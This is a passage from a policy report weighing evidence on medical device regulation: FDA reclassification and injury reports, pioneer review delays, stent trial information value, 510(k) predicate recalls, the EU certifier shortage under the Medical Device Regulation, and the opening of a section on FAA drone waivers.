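Rogers counts deaths, hospitalisations and other serious events in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems. According to the abstract, severe adverse events do not increase after the FDA relaxes its requirements. But the tables show that after moves from Class III to II, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year for each device type, from one every four years. The increase is statistically significant against the matched comparison group and similar in size against the other two. In one alternative model, it is significant against all three. Deaths may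 also have risen by nearly one a year per device type, but the evidence for this is weaker.

Reports may have risen without devices becoming more dangerous, because firms were submitting about four times as many products and more patients were probably using them. Rogers would need the number of injuries per procedure to tell, but only three of the 12 device types could be linked to procedures. The study therefore doesn't show whether a patient with, say, a spinal implant faced a greater risk after the change.

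Rogers's estimate of costs and benefits includes about one extra death a year for each device type moved from Class III to Class II. It puts the cost at $10.9 million, against $32 million in benefits from new patents. Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, questioned how the benefits were calculated in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier draft. He challenged the assumption that a fifth of a patent's market value is a gain to society, and asked whether the firms' research costs had been counted.

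The study finds that when devices moved from Class II to the less strictly regulated Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 per cent compared with what Rogers estimates would otherwise have happened, and deaths may have fallen by 40 to 70 per cent. The share of device types with at least one new patent mentioning safety roughly doubled.

The device types had only 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year before the change, so reports cannot have fallen by 1.8. They increased for all the devices, but much less for the relaxed ones. Fiedler pointed out that MAUDE began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as the FDA was moving many of these devices to Class I. If manufacturers of the comparison devices happened to have more to report, the relaxed devices would look safer even if their safety had not changed. The similar trends before 1996 do little to rule this out, because there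 were so few reports to compare.

Fiedler suggested using only the kinds of report that the database had covered throughout. The 2025 version does something close to this and finds that serious reports from hospitals and others outside the manufacturers fell too. For the 15 types linked to procedures, the fall is at least as large when measured per procedure. Recalls also fell by about half, but only from around seven years after the change. Together these checks make a real improvement plausible, though its size remains doubtful.

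Under-reporting is harder to rule out. Rogers replies that manufacturers must report serious events by law and face criminal penalties if they don't. Yet for more than a decade the FDA let some makers file summaries that never reached MAUDE, its public database. Howard's *Weaknesses in Medical Device Regulation Worsened by Trump Administration* gives the example of surgical staplers, then in Class I. In 2016 MAUDE listed about 100 stapler injuries, while another 10,000 reports were kept out of it, and the total kept out from 2011 to 2018 was 56,000. Comparing two groups of devices cancels out under-reporting only if it stays the same in both.

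Recalls are not fully independent evidence either. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* notes that recalls depend heavily on reports to MAUDE, and that some devices with serious problems, such as the Essure sterilisation implant, left the market without a formal recall.

### Lawsuits as a substitute for review

Rogers attributes the fall in injuries mainly to firms' greater legal liability. In the 1990s, a maker whose device had 510(k) clearance could often defeat an injury claim by citing the clearance. Moving a device down to Class I ended the inspection before sale, but it also removed this defence and exposed the firm to larger damages. The threat of damages may have been a better incentive to make devices safe than the inspection was.

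The threat of a lawsuit deters a firm less when it has little to lose. If *p* is the chance that a defect leads to a lawsuit, *D* the damages and *K* the value of everything the firm owns, its expected loss is *p* × min(*D*, *K*), because bankruptcy wipes out whatever it cannot pay. Suppose a defect has a 10 per cent chance of leading to $50 million in damages, and a redesign costing $1 million would halve that chance. For a company with $500 million, the redesign cuts the expected loss from $5 million to $2.5 million, so it is worth the $1 million. For a start-up with $5 million, it cuts the expected loss only from $500,000 to $250,000, so the start-up saves money by leaving the defect alone, even though the danger to patients is the same.

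This pattern appears in the data, at least among listed companies. After the move to Class I, large firms became over 150 per cent more likely to patent safety-related inventions. Smaller firms responded less, and their injury reports fell less. This complicates the case for relaxing reviews to help small firms, since the firms that gain most from lighter requirements are also the ones that lawsuits discipline least. Rogers suggests requiring firms below a certain size to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer would have its own money at stake and could demand safer products. California's $5 million insurance requirement for autonomous vehicles works similarly, though it applies to large firms too.

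The FDA moved over 200 more device types from Class II to Class I in 2015. By then most of these devices had no special protection in court, so their makers' exposure to lawsuits barely changed. Rogers finds no significant change in injuries from these devices, or in recalls for up to eight years. That supports the idea that lawsuits drove the earlier improvement. It also suggests that firms do not report less simply because their device is in Class I, which answers part of the worry about reporting.

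The 2015 change comes closest of the study's cases to supporting the objection that review reduces competition without improving safety. It added about five new patenting firms a year to a base of about 12 for each device type, and nobody has found more injuries as a result. But the entry figures cover only two years, and serious injuries from such devices are so rare that a small increase could go unnoticed.

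The legal explanation has a timing problem. In 1996 the Supreme Court's decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* weakened the same defence for devices that stayed in Class II. Makers of the device types whose requirements the FDA relaxed in 1998 had therefore already lost much of their protection. Lawsuits may still have made those devices safer, but that would be due more to the Court's decision than to the FDA's.

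### The age of the device

Rogers's other explanation is that engineers and regulators learn how a product fails. When a device is new, a trial may reveal a danger nobody had thought of. After thirty years, its makers know which parts crack and which materials irritate the body, and they can write that knowledge into technical standards. Reviewing another slightly different version then adds little.

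To test this, Rogers compares the change in each device type's safety with the number of years since that type first appeared. Rogers measures safety by the share of reported problems that were serious. This roughly adjusts for changes in how much devices are used, but the share would also fall if people reported more minor faults. When devices moved from Class III to Class II, the share rose for types less than about 30 years old and fell for older ones. For moves from Class II to Class I, the turning point was about 63 years.

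The 30-year figure is based on 25 device types, including some that manufacturers had petitioned for. The 63-year figure is based on 293 types, but the relationship with age is slight and barely distinguishable from chance. A language model supplied many of the introduction dates, and its answers matched dates found by hand fairly well (a correlation of 0.76). The thresholds are more useful as a sign that age matters than as a rule for when to relax a requirement.

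By Rogers's count, over 80 per cent of Class III types are already more than 30 years old, which would make them candidates for lighter review. Fiedler doubts that the results would carry over to them, because the types the FDA moved down had very different profiles from the rest of Class III. The FDA chooses types it thinks lighter rules can make safe enough. One of its conditions for the 1998 changes was that a type had no reported deaths in recent years. An old type still in Class III may be there because the FDA knows how it fails and still considers it dangerous.

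Waiting for a device to mature before relaxing its requirements also has a drawback, because after a move from Class III to II, each extra year of age was associated with about 1.5 fewer additional patents a year. Relaxation therefore encouraged the most invention in the youngest devices, where it was least likely to be safe. Every device type in the study was already on the market, so Rogers applies the findings only to improvements in existing technology, not to the first device of its kind.

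## Medical devices: delay for pioneers and the value of test results

Rogers's results do not show how premarket review affects the pioneer, the first firm to bring a new type of device to the FDA. The pioneer has no earlier application to copy, and the agency may not yet have decided what evidence to ask for. Followers, the firms that apply later with similar devices, can see what the FDA accepted.

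### The pioneer's longer wait

The economist Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) measured the difference. It began as a chapter of Stern's Harvard thesis, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), which covers 847 high-risk devices that the FDA approved from applications submitted between 1977 and 2007. The devices fall into 249 narrow categories, such as silicone breast implants. Stern compared the pioneer in each category with the first firm to apply after the pioneer's approval, controlling for the firm, its number of earlier approvals, the medical specialty, the year and any fast-track status.

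Pioneers spent 7.2 months longer in review. Stern gives the difference as 34 per cent, but the estimate is on a logarithmic scale, so the actual difference is about 40 per cent. Among 693 drugs, by contrast, reviews were about 2 per cent longer for each later place in the order of application, as Carpenter's model predicts. Later devices had shorter reviews, but only because the comparison included the pioneers. When Stern removed them from the data, a firm's place in the order made no clear difference.

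Drug makers know roughly what the FDA expects, because nearly every new drug goes through three phases of clinical trials. Device makers are less sure what they will have to show, since the FDA accepts many kinds of trial and a pacemaker needs different tests from a breast implant. Stern repeats the story of Acorn Cardiovascular, which believed in 2002 that it was close to approval for a device to shrink enlarged hearts. The FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

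Stern estimates that the average delay of 7.2 months costs at least $6.7 million, about 7 per cent of the $94 million that Makower and colleagues reported as the cost of developing a high-risk device. This is the return investors could have earned on the $94 million elsewhere, at 11.5 per cent a year. The estimate assumes that the firm has spent all the money before the delay begins, and it is subject to the weaknesses of the industry survey behind the $94 million figure. Lost sales could cost more. Medtronic, the largest device company, earned 38 per cent of its 2013 revenue from products less than three years old, and from this Stern estimates that the delay costs a device about 8 per cent of its lifetime revenue.

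### Unfamiliar technology or unclear requirements

The obvious explanation for the delay is that reviewers need time to understand a new technology. Stern tested this by looking at familiar devices that the FDA put in a new category because their design had changed. For example, some implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, got a new category because they had two electrodes in the heart instead of one. The FDA already knew how defibrillators worked, so these devices should have had quick reviews if unfamiliar technology caused the delay.

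In eight groups of related heart devices, the first device in a new category took 5.3 to 7.2 months longer to gain approval, even after Stern allowed for whether the FDA had already approved something similar. Being the first device in the whole group added no measurable delay. However, only eight devices could be first in their group, and the estimate for them is so imprecise that it is compatible with an extra delay of ten months. The study therefore doesn't rule out an effect of novelty.

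Stern then looked at how review times changed after the FDA published guidance, a document setting out what an application should contain and how reviewers will judge it. Between 2008 and 2010, the FDA published four such documents covering nine categories of heart device. The guidance for drug-eluting stents, which release a drug to keep the artery open, came out after five makers had applied and four had won approval. The average review then fell from 15.4 months to 8.8. When Stern matched devices in the nine categories with similar ones that had no guidance, the guidance appeared to shorten reviews by 6.1 months, or 41 per cent.

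Only 15 of the applications came after the guidance, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The data also contain only approved devices. If some of the later applications were still under review when Stern collected the data, the slowest reviews would be missing and the improvement would look larger than it was. The FDA wrote each guidance document after seeing several devices of the same kind, so its reviewers might have become faster even without the guidance.

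Even so, the guidance result suggests that much of the delay was avoidable. Stern cites research by Chatterji on device firms backed by venture capital, in which knowing the regulator's procedures predicted success better than technical knowledge did. Experienced firms already know the procedures, and other firms can learn some of what they know from published criteria. But the pioneer, which would gain most from clear criteria, applies before the FDA has enough experience to write them. Stern suggests that firms work with the agency on criteria before they apply. That could shorten the wait, though a pioneer that helps write the criteria might also fit them to its own product.

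### Why small firms seldom go first

A long wait, like California's test miles, is hardest on a firm with no other income, so Stern expected firms with little money to let others go first.

The thesis tests this on heart devices. It counts a firm as financially constrained if it was privately held, had revenue of no more than $500 million a year and did not belong to a larger company. Stern used three definitions, which differ in how they treat firms that larger companies later bought. Depending on the definition, constrained firms made up 6.9 to 17.2 per cent of pioneers and 14.3 to 23.0 per cent of followers. Their share was lower among pioneers under all three definitions, as expected, but the evidence is weak. The data cover only 55 categories of heart device, so 6.9 per cent is about four pioneers, and none of the three differences is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent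 level.

Small firms might also avoid going first for reasons unrelated to the FDA. A pioneer has to persuade doctors to try an unfamiliar treatment and insurers to pay for it, which is easier for a company with a large sales force. Firms that ran out of money before approval don't appear in the data, so the study can't show how many small firms tried to be pioneers and failed.

Followers have an interest in the pioneer's success, because its approval would make it easier for them to get their own devices approved. Stern found possible evidence of this interest in the votes of the FDA's outside advisers. The data cover 1,545 advisers at 110 meetings on new drugs and devices. Advisers with recent financial ties to industry were about 18 per cent more likely than others to vote for a new device, mainly because those with ties to a competitor voted for its rival's product. Stern also allows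 for a simpler explanation, that people who are optimistic about medical technology are more likely both to work with industry and to vote yes.

### What European doctors learned from American trials

A pioneer's trials also produce information about whether its product works, and the firm can't charge everyone who uses that information. Grennan and Town measured the value of this information by comparing coronary stents in Europe and the United States from 2004 to 2013. Regulators in both places checked that stents were safe, but the FDA also required evidence that they were effective, usually from a large randomised trial. The table gives figures from their 2018 draft, which used data from 372 American hospitals and 416 in five European countries.

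| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of manufacturers | 4 | 21 |
| Average number of stents on sale | 11 | 39 |
| Stents with a published trial before entry | 86% | 20% |
| Patients in those trials (median) | 1,313 | 280 |
| Total length of trials (median) | 28 months | 19 months |

Strict testing was probably a less severe barrier to entry than these numbers alone suggest, because the 81 per cent of European stents that never reached the United States accounted for only 23 per cent of the stents that European doctors used. Testing also wasn't the only obstacle, since the firms that stayed out generally had no American sales network. Europe had more makers of the balloons that doctors use to widen arteries too, even though the two places had similar requirements for them, but the gap was smaller than for stents.

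The draft tests whether doctors learned from the American trials by comparing stents on sale in Europe that were in American trials at the time with those that were not. If doctors are learning how good a stent is, their use of it should swing less from month to month as opinions settle. For stents in American trials, a measure of this volatility fell by more than half over two years, and doctors used them more. For the other stents, it fell by about 15 per cent, which could be chance. Use of the two groups was about equally volatile at the start, so there was a similar amount to learn about each.

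Test results sometimes hurt the manufacturer. A stent called CoStar had done well in small early trials, and Johnson & Johnson acquired it before the large trial for the FDA. In that trial it was less effective than existing stents, and its share of the European market collapsed. European patients avoided an inferior stent because of a trial that European law had not required.

According to Grennan and Town, doctors learned almost nothing from using stents in ordinary practice, because nobody systematically recorded which patient got which stent and what happened next. Under a light entry rule, buyers won't necessarily find out later which products are good.

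### Weighing information against access

In the Grennan and Town model, a doctor's valuation of a stent, leaving price aside, is *Q − (ρ/2)σ²*, where *Q* is the stent's expected quality, *σ* is the doctor's uncertainty about it, and *ρ* is how much the doctor dislikes risk. Each extra month of trials reduces *σ* by less than the month before, but adds the same delay for patients and the same cost for the firm. In the draft's estimates, *σ* falls from 0.185 under Europe's rules to 0.143 after 12 extra months of trials and 0.121 after 24, so the second year reduces it about half as much as the first.

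In the published version, Grennan and Town estimate that the best balance was 16 to 17 months or more of trials beyond what Europe required. European patients, hospitals and manufacturers together would have gained 3 to 7 per cent from longer testing. The American rules were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy. Grennan and Town also estimate that Europe would have lost 6.4 per cent if the United States had cut its testing to the European level, because European doctors would no longer have had the American results.

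More testing could still have kept out many products. The draft estimates that, with 12 extra months of trials, between 28 and 73 new stents would have entered the European market in ten years. The estimate is 73 if the cost of trials deters no firms, and 28 under an assumption that deliberately overstates how many would give up. Even in the pessimistic case, patients lose little, because the stents that never reach the market are mostly the weaker ones. Manufacturers already in the market earn more, partly because the rule delays their competitors. For stents, testing probably does protect incumbents, but others benefit too.

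These estimates concern evidence of effectiveness rather than safety, because Grennan and Town found no unsafe stent on sale in Europe and could not study a market without safety checks. The estimates also depend on the product. The draft finds that shorter trials are best when trials are more expensive and when existing treatments are poor, since patients with poor treatments lose more by waiting. If records of ordinary use taught doctors as much as a trial, at no extra cost, the gain would be 15 to 18 per cent. This is an upper limit, because no real system of records is that good or free.

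Firms have some reason to test even without a mandate, because doctors prefer a proven stent. *Regulating New Product Testing* (Collard-Wexler, Grennan and Steck, 2024) models this incentive in a market with room for two competitors, using the stent estimates. In the model, firms tested too little when there were no rules, and the market produced 63 per cent of the benefit that an ideal regulator could achieve. Requiring a minimum amount of testing for every product raised this to 93 per cent. Approving only products whose results passed a quality threshold raised it only to 78 per cent, because a product that everyone expects to be good can pass with little testing, even though doctors would gain most from knowing more about it.

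Collard-Wexler and colleagues also find that the minimum testing requirement should be very low for highly experimental products, because buyers are wary of them and even a modest test may lead a pioneering firm to give up. The model leaves out differences in firms' access to money, so it probably understates how much a required test discourages small firms.

### How a predicate helps followers

Followers avoid far more testing under the 510(k) route for moderate-risk devices than under the route for high-risk ones. The maker of a second high-risk stent still has to run its own trial, even if it can copy the design of the pioneer's trial. A 510(k) applicant can usually rely on comparison with a predicate, which may be a competitor's product. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) note that nearly all medical devices that use AI reach the American market this way, many with little or no clinical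 evaluation.

Comparing a new device with its predicate can't reveal a fault that both share. It can also miss small differences that add up. Suppose laboratory tests cannot detect a 10 per cent rise in a device's failure rate. If each new model fails 10 per cent more often than its predicate, each will look equivalent, but the fifth new model will fail about 61 per cent more often than the original.

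The FDA can even clear a device whose predicate had a Class I recall. This is the most serious kind of recall, for products likely to cause serious injury or death, and is unrelated to the Class I device category. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), published in the medical journal JAMA, examined 156 devices with 510(k) clearance that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates it identified, 56 (44 per cent) had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall.

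The study also found that firms had used 104 of the recalled devices as predicates for 265 newer ones, and that 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices whose matched predicates had not had one. The number of cases is small, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 3.6 to 11.4.

The absolute risk is lower than a ratio of 6.4 may suggest. About 1 per cent of devices that the FDA authorises ever have a Class I recall, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Most recalled cardiovascular devices gained FDA approval*. If the comparison group had the same risk, about 6 in 100 devices with a recalled predicate would have a Class I recall. But a single recalled device may be in use in many thousands of patients.

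A larger study, by Alexander Everhart and colleagues, found a similar pattern among more than 35,000 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, according to a research brief from the University of Minnesota. Devices that cited three or more predicates with a recall in progress were about 81 per cent more likely to be recalled than devices that cited none. This figure can't be compared directly with the ratio of 6.4, which covers only the most serious recalls.

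Neither result proves that faults pass from one device to the next. Some kinds of device are hard to make safely, so a predicate and its successor may fail for separate reasons. A firm can also cite its own earlier product as the predicate, in which case careless manufacturing could explain both recalls. RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory specialists, quotes the objection that a recall may result from a change made to a sound product after the FDA cleared it.

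Only about a quarter of the predicates in the JAMA study had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next device, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*. In the other cases, the recall came later, so reviewers could not have known about it. A ban on recalled predicates would therefore have stopped only a minority of these clearances, and some of the affected firms would have found another predicate.

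Joseph Ross, who co-wrote the study, told Fierce Biotech that Congress would have to change the law to solve the problem. The FDA has made smaller changes itself. In September 2023 it advised firms, in non-binding draft guidance, to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. Since 2019, makers of some well-understood types of device have also been able to show that their product meets FDA performance criteria instead of testing it against a predicate. This keeps a faulty predicate from setting the standard and spares new firms from having to obtain and test a competitor's device.

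Requiring clinical trials for more devices would catch some faults, but probably not most of the ones that lead to recalls. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes an analysis of 193 high-risk devices that went through the full approval process between 2014 and 2023. Most features of the devices, their trials and their reviews were not significantly associated with later recalls, though with so few devices the analysis could have missed modest effects. The researchers conclude that regulators also need to monitor devices closely after approval.

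### Pioneers, followers and experienced firms

Being first can still be profitable despite the longer review. In Stern's data, the average pioneer had the market to itself for 3.8 years before the FDA approved a second device, about six times as long as its extra wait. Part of that period exists because followers must also run trials and pass a review. The review therefore costs the pioneer money before approval but protects it from competition afterwards. A rich firm can afford to wait for that benefit, but a start-up may run out of money first.

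Experience helps, but it doesn't remove the delay. Stern's comparison accounts for how many approvals a firm already had, so inexperience alone can't explain the pioneers' extra 7.2 months. Even a firm that has dealt with the FDA for decades has to find out what evidence the agency will want for an entirely new type of device.

For moderate-risk devices, followers have the advantage, and many of them are small enough to qualify for the FDA's reduced fees. Most firms that make De Novo requests, which are for new kinds of device, also qualify. These firms are pioneers of a sort, which is evidence that small firms don't always wait for others to go first. The fee discount and Stern's thesis define a small firm differently, and the periods don't overlap. Still, the contrast suggests that small firms are willing to go first when they can afford to produce the required evidence.

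## Europe's stricter device law and its shortage of certifiers

While the FDA was relaxing its requirements for some devices, the European Union was tightening its own. Its Medical Device Regulation, passed in 2017 and applied from May 2021, demands more evidence than the law it replaced. Private certifiers have to check that evidence, and for several years there were too few of them.

### How certification works

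In the EU, makers of most low-risk medical devices can declare for themselves that their products comply. Makers of other devices have to find a certifier, called a notified body, whose authorisation covers that kind of product, and sign a contract with it. A notified body is generally a private company that a national authority has authorised to assess products under EU law.

The certifier audits the firm's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and monitoring its products. It also examines technical documents, including the clinical evidence. The riskiest devices need a second certificate for the product itself. The firm can then put the CE mark on its device and sell it throughout the EU. It must have its certificates renewed at least every five years.

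The firm pays for all this, and a certifier that is too busy can turn the firm away. Beddoe-Rosendo, Heaysman and colleagues (2023) note in *Medical device regulatory challenges in the UK are affecting innovation* that in the United States the FDA will meet a firm to discuss its application in advance, but certifiers are forbidden to do so. This gives an advantage to firms that have been through the process before.

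### What the new law added

The old system had lost much of its credibility after a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, sold certified breast implants filled with industrial silicone. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* (Svempe, 2024) also cites a 2016 study by Thomas Hwang and colleagues, which found more recalls among devices approved first in Europe than among those approved first in the United States.

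The new law requires more firms to run their own clinical trials. A firm can still rely on data from an equivalent device, but for implants and the highest-risk devices it needs a contract giving it continuing access to the other maker's technical documents. Svempe calls getting such a contract almost impossible in a competitive market. For these devices, an established firm can build on its own earlier device, while a start-up has to persuade a competitor or run a trial. An American firm using the 510(k) route can cite a rival's device as its predicate without the rival's permission.

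The law also moved many products, including most medical software, into higher risk classes. In one survey of manufacturers, about 15 per cent of the devices on sale under the old rules were due to move to a higher class and need a certifier for the first time. Certifiers therefore had to assess more products and check more in each one.

At the same time, the certifiers lost their old authorisations and had to apply again, because they had interpreted the previous rules inconsistently and one of them had certified the French implant maker. Each had to show that it had enough qualified and independent staff, and pass an inspection by national and EU experts. This was a reasonable precaution, but it reduced the supply of assessors just as demand for them was rising.

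### Applications and certificates

The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the European Commission paid for, surveys every certifier. The table gives running totals for medical devices, but the count of certifiers includes one that assesses only diagnostic tests, which fall under a separate law.

| Date | Certifiers | Applications filed | Certificates issued |
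|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Not given | 2,721 | 340 |
| March 2023 | 39 | 10,818 | 2,951 |
| October 2023 | 41 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| October 2024 | 51 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| October 2025 | 52 | 33,107 | 17,507 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

One application can lead to several certificates, and nearly 10,000 of the applications were for changes to existing certificates, so the gap between the last two columns does not directly measure the backlog. Only about half of the certificates were first-time ones. Applications fall slightly at the end because some certifiers changed how they count.

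The shortage was still severe in 2023. Certifiers estimated that they could issue 6,300 certificates a year, according to Beddoe-Rosendo and colleagues, but more than 14,000 old ones were due to expire in 2024. Replacing them would have taken over two years, even if the certifiers had accepted no new products.

The EU responded by extending the deadline. Devices with old certificates can now stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro*. Some diagnostic tests have until the end of 2029. To qualify, a firm generally had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign a contract with a certifier by September 2024.

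The extension probably prevented shortages in hospitals, but it helped only products already on the market. An established firm can keep selling its old device until it gets the new certificate, while an entrant has to finish the whole process before its first sale and compete with thousands of older products for the certifiers' time. In the manufacturers' survey, only 9 per cent of applications covered devices that had never been certified or that needed a certifier for the first time.

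### How long it takes and what it costs

Manufacturers report longer waits than certifiers do. In February 2026, 51 per cent of certifiers put the average time from contract to certificate at 13 to 18 months for a firm that needs both kinds of certificate, and 41 per cent said it was longer. For the same survey programme, the Austrian National Public Health Institute asked manufacturers about the period up to October 2025. Of those who could answer, 54 per cent said it took more than 18 months, including 33 per cent who said more than two years. Part of the difference may arise because the certifiers' figures count each certifier equally, however many clients it has.

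Manufacturers also spend time before they sign a contract with a certifier. Preparing an application most often takes 6 to 12 months, and 42 per cent of manufacturers then waited more than three months for a signed contract.

Certifiers are responsible for only part of the delay. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports certifiers' estimate that a file spends 58 per cent of the process with the manufacturer and 42 per cent with the certifier. If that split holds for an 18-month assessment, the certifier has the file for seven or eight months, which is the most that adding assessors could save. Only 14 of 52 certifiers say that most of the applications they receive are complete. Experienced firms presumably lose less time to incomplete applications.

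The direct costs are moderate. The table shows medians from 43 to 54 manufacturers, depending on the item.

| | Quality system certificate | Product certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of the first certificate | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| Certifier's fees for it | €32,500 | €50,000 |
| Yearly cost of keeping it | €30,000 | €30,000 |

The averages are higher, about €89,000 and €195,000 for a first certificate, because a few firms paid far more than the rest. The figures also leave out some of the clinical work. Europe's fees are well above the $7,163 that a small firm pays the FDA to review a 510(k) application. Firms also face yearly costs whether or not the product sells, so they may decide that a product with low sales isn't worth keeping.

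### Predicted and reported withdrawals

According to Svempe, European doctors' representatives warned in 2022 that up to 75 per cent of devices in some countries were at risk of becoming unavailable. The EU then extended the deadline, so nobody can tell whether that forecast would have come true. Surveys of firms' plans are also forecasts. Of the 49 makers of diagnostic tests that answered the institute's latest survey, 22 planned to withdraw some products in the coming months, but firms lobbying for lighter rules have reason to sound pessimistic.

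Reports of what firms have already done are better evidence. Of 152 device makers in the survey, 73 (48 per cent) had stopped supplying some devices to the EU since 2021. EY consultants working for the Commission found that more than half of EU device companies had reduced their product ranges, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*.

In explaining the withdrawals, 46 of the 73 firms said that a product's revenue did not justify the cost of approving it again, and 37 mentioned low sales. Only one mentioned recalls or safety concerns. By the standard this report uses to judge exits, these answers support the objection to costly tests. But some of the withdrawals were ordinary turnover, since 16 firms were replacing products and 14 had products at the end of their lives. One firm said it lacked enough clinical data for its high-risk implants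 and that collecting the data would cost too much relative to their sales. The law's supporters could fairly reply that such a product should not be on sale without that evidence.

Neither figure measures how many products or firms have left the market. A firm that dropped one catheter out of 300 counts the same as one that dropped nearly everything. The institute's sample included only firms that chose to respond, so it missed any that had already closed. Because the EU had no complete register of devices on sale when the law took effect, nobody can compare the market before and after.

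The evidence on small firms is similarly mixed. Svempe's review reports that most lack the money for large trials, and that some may have to merge with larger companies. Yet the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that at the end of 2025, about 90 per cent of certifiers' clients whose size was known had no more than 250 employees. Small firms are clearly getting contracts, but most device makers are small to begin with, and the figure leaves out firms that gave up.

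Finding a certifier has become easier. By December 2025, 48 of the 52 certifiers for medical devices were accepting new clients. By February 2026, certifiers had refused only 30 of nearly 33,000 applications citing a lack of their own resources. The count of 30 understates the problem because it excludes firms turned away before applying.

A team at King's College London had that experience in Britain, which kept rules based on the older EU law after Brexit and has its own certifiers. The team was developing a virtual reality tool for planning operations, which needed a certifier only because it took measurements. In 2023, three British certifiers covered that type of device, and none had room for a new customer. One said it would need at least six months just to decide whether it could take the project. The research grant would not last that long, so the team removed the measuring function.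 Beddoe-Rosendo and colleagues, who describe the case, say the simpler tool offers less to doctors and patients. The case would not appear in a count of applications or refusals.

### No measured effect on safety

In 2024, Svempe found no data showing whether devices had become safer or recalls rarer. Surveys since then have measured certificates, costs and delays, not injuries. This lack of evidence doesn't mean the law has failed, because many devices are still sold under their old certificates and the law's full effect has yet to appear. The law also requires manufacturers to monitor their products more closely, which could increase the number of reported problems even if patients experienced fewer.

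A convincing study of the law's effect on patients would compare injuries per patient for similar devices, some already certified under the new law and some not. It would also count the harm to patients who could no longer get a useful device. Until someone does such a study, there is fairly good evidence from Europe that stricter review delayed products and led firms to drop some, but almost none on how much patients benefited.

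### The proposed revision

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the law. The proposal would set time limits for certifiers' assessments and make their practices more consistent, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). It would also replace five-year certificates with open-ended ones. The Commission estimates that the changes would save €3.3 billion a year, according to EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025).

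Industry broadly supports the plan. MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' association, said in May that open-ended certificates and simpler handling of changes would reduce bureaucracy while keeping patients safe. Both measures would also free assessors for other work. If the roughly 9,700 first-time certificates issued by February 2026 came up for renewal evenly over five years, certifiers would handle over 1,900 renewals a year, about a third of the number of certificates they issued in the previous 12 months. Established firms would benefit most directly because they hold the most certificates, but entrants would gain if certifiers used the freed time to assess new products.

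Time limits could also help small firms, since they would know how much money they needed to survive the wait. But time limits would not increase the number of trained assessors, and a short-staffed certifier might meet them by declining difficult applications, which often come from firms with new technology.

Critics worry that faults would go unnoticed for longer without regular renewal. Before the proposal, the S&D Group, the European Parliament's centre-left group, opposed ending renewals without a proper assessment of the consequences in its statement *S&Ds*. TÜV-Verband, an association representing German certifiers, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that fewer independent checks would create safety gaps. It would rather reduce checks and costs only for manufacturers with a proven record. Its members earn money from the checks, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make the argument wrong.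 Its alternative would also favour incumbents, because entrants have no record.

The revision is not yet law. Parliament's health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the Commission's plan, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states adopted their own position on 8 December. Pharma Deutschland complains in *MDR-Reform* that this position keeps a duty to renew certificates, so Parliament and the member states may still have to settle one of the main disputes.

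### When waiting costs more than the test

When assessors are scarce, waiting for certification can cost a start-up far more than the fees. Suppose a start-up with 15 employees spends €100,000 a month. At the survey's median prices, its first two certificates cost about €150,000. If it waits 18 months for them, it spends €1.8 million over that time, or 12 times as much. Some of that pays for useful work, such as developing the next product, but the start-up has to raise all of it before it can sell anything. A discount on the fees would hardly help, because it would not shorten the wait.

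An established firm with other income is better placed, even if its application takes just as long. It usually has a certifier already, which mattered a great deal in 2023, when many certifiers were refusing new customers. A busy certifier also has good commercial reasons to keep a client with dozens of products and tidy files, though no survey has measured whether large clients get faster service. Requiring an assessment before there are enough people to carry it out is enough to give large firms an advantage, even if the rules don't favour them and certifiers don't intend to.

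## Drone waivers in the United States

An American business that wants to fly a drone in a way the standard rules forbid applies directly to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a waiver, whereas a European device maker has to find a private certifier with capacity. The application is mostly a written argument that the flight will be safe, so it should cost far less than a clinical trial or 50,000 test miles. Most applications still fail. The FAA eventually replaced individual waivers for night flying, the most requested kind, with a general rule.

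### What the 2016 rule allows

In June 2016 the FAA published Part 107, its rule for drones weighing less than 55 pounds. The pilot or an observer must keep the drone in sight, and the drone must give way to all other aircraft. At first the rule also banned flights at night and over people. A business that stays within these limits doesn't need permission for each kind of flight, but it needs a waiver to go beyond them, for instance to have one pilot fly several drones at once.

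GAO's *Drones* (2023), a report by the audit office of Congress, describes what an applicant for a waiver must submit. One document explains the planned flights, their location and limits, and the procedures the crew will follow. Another lists what could go wrong and what the operator will do about it. An applicant who wants to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) must also explain how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. The FAA's Flight Standards Service reviews the application, and the agency's air traffic staff also review some requests. The FAA may grant the waiver if it finds the operator can fly safely under the waiver's terms.

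### How many applications succeed

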